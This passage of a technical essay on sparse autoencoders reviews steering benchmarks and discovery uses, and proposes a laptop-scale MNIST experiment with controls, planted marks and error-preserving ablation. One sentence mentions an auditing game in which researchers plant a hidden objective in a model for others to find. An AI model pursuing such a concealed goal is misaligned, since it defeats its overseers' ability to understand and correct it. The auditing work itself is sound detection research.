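or 0 if any of the ratings is 0. In one example, an experimenter strengthened a latent for alcohol and asked Gemma how to say "good evening" in French. Gemma answered "Bonsoir" and added a warning about excessive drinking. The ratings were 1, 2 and 2, which gives 1.5. With a latent for China strengthened, Gemma answered a question about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing. The concept rating was 2, but the instruction rating was 0, so the overall score was 0. A method therefore has to add the concept without making the model ignore the question.

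The examples come from Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, who argue that AxBench underestimated SAEs by using poorly labelled latents. AxBench relied on automatic descriptions from the website Neuronpedia. Jørgensen and Hansen instead matched latents to the tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. For each post, they calculated the share of tokens on which a latent fired, and counted the latent as a detection if the share passed a threshold. They then scored how well the detections matched each tag. If r is the share of tagged posts that the latent detects and f is the share of untagged posts that it wrongly detects, the score is

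2r / (1 + r + 999f).

The large number means that false detections lower the score sharply. A latent that finds half of the baseball posts with no false detections scores 0.67, while one that finds 90 per cent but also fires on 1 per cent of other posts scores 0.15. Jørgensen and Hansen chose this weighting after tuning on some of the sites. They suggest that it works because people often leave minor topics out of their tags, so only frequent mentions of a topic are a reliable sign.

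They ignored tags with fewer than 50 posts and dropped latents with little predicted effect on the output. From the remaining pairs of latents and tags, they kept the 50 best for each site. They chose the steering strength separately for each pair, whereas AxBench had used one strength for all latents. In the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 chat model, latents for several of the sites steered about as well as LoRA, a method that retrains a model through small added tables of weights, had in AxBench. Prompting still did better than the latents. The same approach did not work well on Llama 3.1 8B.

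The improvement probably comes mostly from choosing better latents. Jørgensen and Hansen tested 100 random latents with Neuronpedia labels and got scores close to those in AxBench. Latents chosen by their method did better than random ones, even with Neuronpedia labels.

But the comparison with LoRA isn't equal. AxBench starts with a concept and tests how well each method can produce it, while Jørgensen and Hansen kept only concepts for which they had found a good latent. They also took the LoRA scores from AxBench instead of testing LoRA on the new concepts. Prompting scored higher on the new concepts than on the old ones, possibly because simple tags are easier for the model to follow, and LoRA might have scored higher on them too. The study shows that some latents can steer the model well, but not that an SAE will contain such a latent for a concept chosen in advance.

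### Why a clear latent can steer badly

A latent's label usually describes the text that activates it, which may differ from the text it produces. Arad and colleagues (2025) distinguish input features, which mainly capture patterns in the input, from output features, which have an understandable effect on the output. An input feature for baseball could fire on every mention of the sport without making the model write about it. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) builds on Arad and colleagues' work, as do Jørgensen and Hansen. In Jørgensen and Hansen's tests, choosing latents by their output effect added only a modest improvement once they had matched the latents to tags.

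Hoang and colleagues tested whether a latent has the same effect across many contexts. They removed one latent at a time from the reconstruction and recorded how all the next-token logits changed. If the changes always point in the same direction, the latent should work as a reusable control. Such latents were rare in all three SAE designs they tried on Gemma-2-2B, each with about 65,000 latents.

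The effects of removing a latent depended on its role. Some latents were active when the model copied a word from earlier in the text. Removing one of these affected whichever word the model was about to copy, so its effects scattered widely. Latents connected with facts, such as the country a city is in, had more orderly effects, but these usually still spanned several directions. A latent can thus have a clear role in a computation without having a single effect on the output. Hoang and colleagues removed latents rather than strengthening them, so the results don't directly measure how well each latent steers the model.

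Simple averages can also provide a steering direction. To make a model answer in German, one can take the average of its activation vectors on German text and subtract their average on other text. CLaS-Bench, a 2026 benchmark by Gurgurov and colleagues, compares this difference of means in the residual stream with its SAE counterpart in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that the residual-stream version scored 84.5 and the SAE version 42.3 on a combined measure of whether answers are in the target language and relevant.

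A short calculation shows how the SAE could lose information here. Every activation vector x equals its reconstruction x̂ plus an error e, so the difference between the two averages is

Δx = W_dec Δz + Δe,

where Δz is the difference between the latents' average activations and Δe is the difference between the average errors. A direction built from all the latents contains only the first term. It therefore misses anything about the language that the SAE failed to reconstruct. Using only a few latents misses more, though it could help if the discarded latents represent irrelevant differences between the two sets of texts.

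The benchmark doesn't show how much of the gap comes from this cause. The best residual-stream setting used layer 20, while the best SAE setting used layer 25, which leaves fewer later layers to act on the change and may represent language differently. Lamsiyah and colleagues treat the result as an advantage for one complete procedure over another, because the two differed in the layers available and in how their settings were chosen. Testing both methods at both layers would separate the effect of the SAE from the effect of the layer.

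### Discovering concepts without labels

Probes and differences of means have an advantage in all these tests because researchers specify what to look for. Peng and colleagues (2025) argue that SAEs are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to acting on known ones. An SAE needs no labels, so it can point researchers to a property that nobody thought to test. The member of the DeepMind team similarly said on LessWrong that most of the interesting uses of SAEs were in discovery and generating hypotheses. One such discovery is the latent for a toxic persona in GPT-4o.

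Sparse autoencoders should also be compared with simpler methods when they are used for discovery. Kantamneni and colleagues used latents to find two hidden problems in their datasets, then found that simpler methods could reveal both. One dataset labels texts as written by a person or by ChatGPT. A latent that fired mainly on full stops separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.82, because the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts more often ended in a space. When they later ran their logistic regression over 2.8 million tokens of other text, it too responded most strongly to punctuation. The latent still made the discovery more convenient, because people can look up existing examples and descriptions of latents online.

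The other problem was in CoLA, a widely used collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One latent often fired on ungrammatical sentences that were labelled "grammatical". Three language models then classified 1,000 of the sentences, and their majority vote differed from the label for a quarter of them. Logistic regression also flagged wrongly labelled sentences, so the discovery didn't require an SAE. But where the vote and the label differed, the single latent matched the vote much more often than logistic regression did, probably because logistic regression was trained on the wrong labels and the SAE was trained without them. Over all the sentences, the two methods were about equally accurate, so the latent must have done worse on those with correct labels.

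Marks also describes an auditing game in which teams search for a hidden objective that other researchers have planted in a model. Searching the training data by meaning proved a good alternative to interpretability methods. Another participant in the discussion compared SAEs to clustering algorithms, which can also suggest hypotheses without finding the model's true units. He thought it unclear whether SAEs suggest better hypotheses than methods that need no access to a model's activations. These cases show that SAEs can lead people to things they had not looked for, but not that SAEs are better at discovery than other methods. Showing that would require comparing how many such things people find with each method in the same amount of time.

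Marks also disputes the division between discovering unknown concepts and acting on known ones. He attributes only about 35 per cent of the expected value of interpretability to unexpected discoveries, and sees more value in cases where people know what they want to change but have no data that isolates it. His example is a classifier that predicts a person's profession from a short biography, trained on data in which gender and profession always go together. The labels can't show whether the classifier relies on gender, and an ordinary probe for gender would need examples that the data doesn't contain. But a person can read the descriptions of the latents the classifier uses and remove those about gender. Deleting gendered words from the biographies also worked well in a later test. Marks accepts that the task was easier than he had thought and is now less confident that the method will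 work on harder tasks, but he maintains that few other methods could work when there is no list of words to delete.

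## How can a project on a tiny network test for features beyond neurons?

A fair test of a sparse autoencoder needs repeated runs and several comparison methods, which take a lot of compute on a language model. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, each autoencoder took about 12 hours on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor. On a digit classifier, the same controls take seconds or minutes per run on a laptop. The experiment proposed here combines published controls, and its closest template is the MNIST work of Bereska and colleagues, who trained autoencoders on classifiers of the same type.

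### Networks and dictionaries

The experimenter trains three classifiers, each with 784 inputs, ten outputs and one hidden ReLU layer of 16, 64 or 256 neurons. Superposition is most likely in the 16-neuron network, where the ten digit classes alone could take up most of the dimensions. Bereska and colleagues trained for 100 passes through the data in batches of 128 images, which is a reasonable starting point.

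The experimenter then runs the 60,000 training images through each trained classifier and stores the activation vectors. At four bytes per number, the widest layer needs about 61 megabytes. Bereska and colleagues took their activations from the test set, but using training images leaves the 10,000 test images free, half for choosing settings and half for the final results.

Each layer gets dictionaries with expansion factors of 1, 4 and 16. For 64 neurons and 256 latents, the number of autoencoder parameters is

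64 × 256 + 256 × 64 + 256 + 64 = 33,088.

The autoencoder's parameters are the encoder weights, the decoder weights, one encoder bias per latent and one decoder bias per neuron. Bereska and colleagues used the same weights for encoding and decoding and left out the decoder bias, which would give 16,640 parameters.

Running both an L1 penalty and TopK is worthwhile, because tests with planted features have given conflicting results about which works better. TopK did best in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, but *Beyond SAEs* (2026) reports nearly the opposite for about 12,000 planted features.

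| Design | Variance explained | Recovery of planted features | Agreement between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 44% | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| TopK | 41% | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| BatchTopK | 45% | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Matryoshka | 44% | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Matching pursuit | 47% | 0.01 | 0.00 |

The design with the best reconstruction had the worst recovery. Agreement between runs was high only where recovery was also high. These results come from one setting of the artificial data, so they aren't enough to justify choosing the ReLU design for MNIST.

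A project could manage six sparsity settings, using K = 2, 4 and 8 and three L1 penalties that give about the same numbers of active latents. With nine combinations of layer and dictionary size and five random starts each, this makes 270 autoencoders. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each vector. If an ordinary laptop does 50 billion operations per second, which is a guess, 100 passes through the data would take about 24 seconds for the 33,088-parameter autoencoder and 25 minutes for the largest. Training all 270 would take about 18 hours, or five hours without the largest dictionary size.

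### What to measure

L0 comes first, because the other measurements are only comparable between dictionaries with similar sparsity. The second measurement is variance explained,

1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h is an activation vector, ĥ is its reconstruction and h̄ is the average activation vector. A value of 0 means that the reconstruction is no better than always using the average.

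The third is the classifier's accuracy when the reconstruction replaces its hidden activations. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives an accuracy of about 90 per cent for a linear model that reads the pixels directly, and 95 to 98 per cent for a network with a few hundred hidden neurons. If replacement lowers accuracy from 97 to 90 per cent, the classifier does no better than a model without a hidden layer.

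The next test is how well the five random starts agree, measured with the one-to-one matching of directions that Fel and colleagues used. The result should be compared with the agreement expected by chance, which depends strongly on the width of the layer. Among 256 random directions, the best match for another random direction has a similarity of about 0.34 in 64 dimensions, but about 0.64 in 16. Gerasimov and colleagues used a similarity threshold of 0.7 for matches in GPT-2's 768 dimensions. With the same threshold in 16 dimensions, about a fifth of random directions would have a match.

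The fifth measurement tests whether a person can describe what a unit responds to. One person looks at training images from the unit's whole range of activation and writes a label. A second person sees the label and 20 test images, ten with high activation and ten with low, and picks the ones they expect to have high activation. Neither knows whether the unit is a latent, a neuron or something else. Neurons are active on far more images than latents, so "high" should mean the top 5 per cent of images for every unit. Some of the low images should show the same digit as the high ones, since otherwise the label "some kind of 7" could score perfectly.

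Testing 30 units from each of six sources takes 3,600 judgements, or about three hours at three seconds each. Someone guessing would get at least 15 out of 20 right on about 2 per cent of units, or about four of the 180.

### Ablation that keeps the reconstruction error

The last measurement is the effect of removing a latent. Stevens and colleagues left the reconstruction error in place when they changed one latent in an image network. For any number of latents, the same edit is

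h′ = h + D(z′ − z),

where D is the dictionary, and z and z′ are the latents' activations before and after the change.

Passing the edited reconstruction to the output layer instead would also delete the reconstruction error, which can make a latent look too important. Suppose that, for one image, output 8 leads the next-highest output by 2.0, with the latent contributing 0.3 of this lead and the error contributing 1.5. Removing the latent from the reconstruction cuts the lead to 0.2, so the latent looks decisive. If the error is kept, the lead falls only to 1.7. This matters most for poor autoencoders, because their larger errors can make their latents appear more important.

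In a classifier with one hidden layer, we can calculate exactly how removing a latent changes each output. Removing latent i lowers output k by zᵢ(uₖ·dᵢ), where zᵢ is the latent's activation, dᵢ is its direction, and uₖ is the list of weights from the hidden neurons to that output.

Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that keeping the error doesn't guarantee a realistic activation vector. In a ReLU layer, negative numbers in h′ are an easy warning sign, because the layer could never produce them. They also list several controls. A null edit, with z′ equal to z, should change nothing. Moving h the same distance in a random direction shows how much any disturbance of that size affects the output. Replacing a latent's activation with its value on another image is more natural than always using zero. The experimenter should also check whether outputs unrelated to the label change.

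Even a successful edit can be misleading. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a direction with two parts. One part varies with the property of interest but has no effect on the output. The other can affect the output but is normally inactive. Copying the value along this direction from another input makes the variation in the first part activate the second, which changes the answer by a route the network doesn't normally use.

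In the 64-neuron classifier, at least 55 dimensions of h have no effect on the answer, so a latent may detect something the classifier doesn't use. One check is to remove those dimensions and see whether the latent's encoder can still tell the relevant images apart. If it can't, the latent detects something that doesn't affect the answer.

### Comparisons

Fel and colleagues show that several older methods, including principal component analysis, solve the same basic problem as a sparse autoencoder. All of them look for codes Z and a dictionary D that minimise

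‖A − ZDᵀ‖²,

where A has one activation vector per row. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) allows no negative numbers in the codes or the directions, so it builds each vector by adding parts together. It requires non-negative data, which a ReLU layer provides. In larger image networks, sparse autoencoders reconstructed activations better than the older methods at the same sparsity, but agreed less between runs.

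| Comparison | What it rules out if the latents do clearly better |
|---|---|
| Single neurons | The network's own units are already as good |
| Principal components | Any directions that capture a lot of variance would do |
| NMF | A small set of additive parts would do |
| Frozen random dictionary | A large number of random directions would do |
| Untrained classifier | The latents only reflect regularities in the images |

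For neurons and principal components, keeping only the K largest values for each image gives the same sparsity as TopK. On the 64-neuron layer, NMF should have fewer than 64 components, such as 16 or 32, because with 64 it could copy the neurons.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* recommends training the frozen dictionary with the same data and settings as the ordinary one. Its random directions should be drawn from a Gaussian with the same covariance as the real activations, which makes it a harder baseline to beat. The paper also recommends comparing the two dictionaries on each measure separately instead of giving a single pass or fail.

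The untrained classifier needs new autoencoders because its activations are different. Its predictions are also meaningless at first, so accuracy and ablation would be useless as measures. Training only the output layer solves this and leaves the hidden weights random.

### Planting marks with known answers

None of these comparisons reveals the classifier's true features, but the experimenter can supply some known ones by adding marks to the images and training the network to detect them. Dividing each 28-by-28 image into squares of 4 by 4 pixels gives 24 squares around the border, where digits rarely have ink. Each of these squares gets its own small mark, which appears in 2 per cent of images. The network has 34 outputs, one for each of the ten digits and one for each of the 24 marks.

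The 16-neuron network must then represent more features than it has neurons, while the 64-neuron network has enough neurons for all of them. The marks can also share dimensions because only about 8 per cent of images contain two or more.

The marks must appear independently of each other and of the digits, because reconstruction alone can't reliably separate features that always occur together (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026).

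Before looking for latents, the experimenter should check which marks the network's outputs identify correctly. If the outputs miss a mark, the autoencoder may have nothing to recover. For each remaining mark, the experimenter runs the same images with and without the mark and takes the average change in the activation vector as the mark's direction. If the change points in very different directions for different images, the mark has no single direction for the autoencoder to find.

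A latent that recovers a mark should have a direction close to the mark's and fire when the mark is present. *SynthSAEBench* measures how well a latent's firing matches a feature by precision, the share of the latent's activations that are correct, and recall, the share of the feature's appearances that the latent catches. Suppose a mark appears in 100 of 5,000 test images, and a latent fires on 90 of them and on 30 others. Its precision is 0.75, its recall is 0.90, and its F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, is 0.82. High precision with low recall would be a sign of feature absorption.

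Planted marks combine known image contents with a network that has to use them. Both parts of this test have published precedents. Fel and colleagues made collages of known objects, but they used networks that had not learned to identify those particular objects. *SynthSAEBench* plants 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time, but it generates the activation vectors directly instead of taking them from a trained network.

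Two variations would make the test harder. The first would let one mark appear only alongside another. This would encourage absorption by creating the same conditions as in *SynthSAEBench*, where some features can appear only when a more general "parent" feature is present. The second uses the same images but trains the network to report only the digits. If the autoencoder still finds the marks, the hidden layer carries information about them even though the task doesn't require it.

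The scoring program also needs to be tested. Chanin scored a perfect dictionary, with the true directions and activations, and dictionaries with random weights or shuffled directions. In the tiny-network project, a dictionary built from the measured directions of the marks should score close to 1 for direction, and a random one should score at chance.

### Reading the results

The results on the planted marks help explain a negative result on ordinary MNIST. If the autoencoders recover the marks from the 16-neuron network but find nothing better than neurons in the ordinary 64-neuron classifier, that classifier may have no features beyond its neurons that this method can detect. If they also miss the marks, the negative result is weak evidence that such features are absent, because the autoencoders failed even on features known to be there.

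| Result on ordinary MNIST | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Neurons do as well as latents on labels and ablation | No evidence of features beyond neurons |
| Latents beat neurons, but principal components or NMF do as well | Features spread over neurons, but no sign of more features than dimensions |
| Latents have clear labels, but so do those from the untrained classifier | The labels describe the digits, not what the classifier learned |
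| A frozen random dictionary does as well on some measure | That measure can't show that the directions are right |
| Labels are clear, but ablation does no more than a random change | The layer contains the property, but the answer may not depend on it |
| More latents than neurons recur, beat every comparison and have distinct effects | Good evidence of superposition |

The last result is most likely in the 16-neuron network. In the other two, the extra latents in a larger dictionary may only divide up a continuous feature such as slant, so finding them isn't enough to show more features. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) warns that an autoencoder may do this instead of learning rarer features. The planted marks can reveal this, because the autoencoder would recover them less well as the dictionary grew.

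Latents, like neurons, may compensate for each other when one is removed, so the experimenter should also remove similar latents together before concluding that the network doesn't use them.

### A first language model

Pythia-70M is a sensible next model because it is small and has open dictionaries and published examples to follow, though it is old and weak by current standards. Bereska and colleagues used dictionaries with 32,768 latents for the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of all six layers, and read the activations with the nnsight library. Enkhbayar used a dictionary for the residual stream with SAELens, a library for loading and training sparse autoencoders. Enkhbayar's paper gives that dictionary's expansion factor as 8, but the dictionary has 32,768 latents for 512 dimensions, which is a factor of 64.

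A laptop with 8 gigabytes of memory should be enough, even without a graphics processor. At four bytes per number, the model takes about 280 megabytes and one dictionary about 134 megabytes. Activation vectors from a million tokens would take another 2 gigabytes, so it is better to process text in batches than to store all the vectors. Training a new dictionary takes much more time than using an existing one.

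A good first project is to choose a property that a program can recognise, find the latent that matches it best on one set of texts, and test that latent on another set. Separate texts are needed because a test that wrongly accepts 1 per cent of 32,768 latents would produce about 328 false matches. Enkhbayar's artificial copies of latents offer a further control, although the 77.4 per cent accuracy in that study was measured on the same sentences that trained the classifier. The experimenter can then ablate the latent while keeping the autoencoder's reconstruction error, and compare the effect with that of a random change of the same size.

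Someone who prefers images could use CLIP ViT-B/32, which has open dictionaries from the Prisma toolkit. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* compared latents from four of its layers with random ones and found that they weren't always easy to tell apart by eye. Someone who wants a newer language model could use the smallest Gemma 3, which has 270 million parameters that take about 1.1 gigabytes. Gemma Scope 2 includes dictionaries for it.

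Several parts of the MNIST experiment don't carry over to a language model. The exact formula for a latent's effect no longer holds, because later layers transform the change before it reaches the output. The residual stream has no neurons, so a fair comparison with neurons needs an MLP's hidden activations, which the open dictionaries for MLP outputs don't cover. The untrained control requires training a new dictionary on a randomly initialised Pythia. Planting features would require retraining the language model on altered text, which takes far more computing power than retraining a digit classifier. Settings such as K = 4 won't transfer, since text may need many more latents at once than a handwritten digit does.
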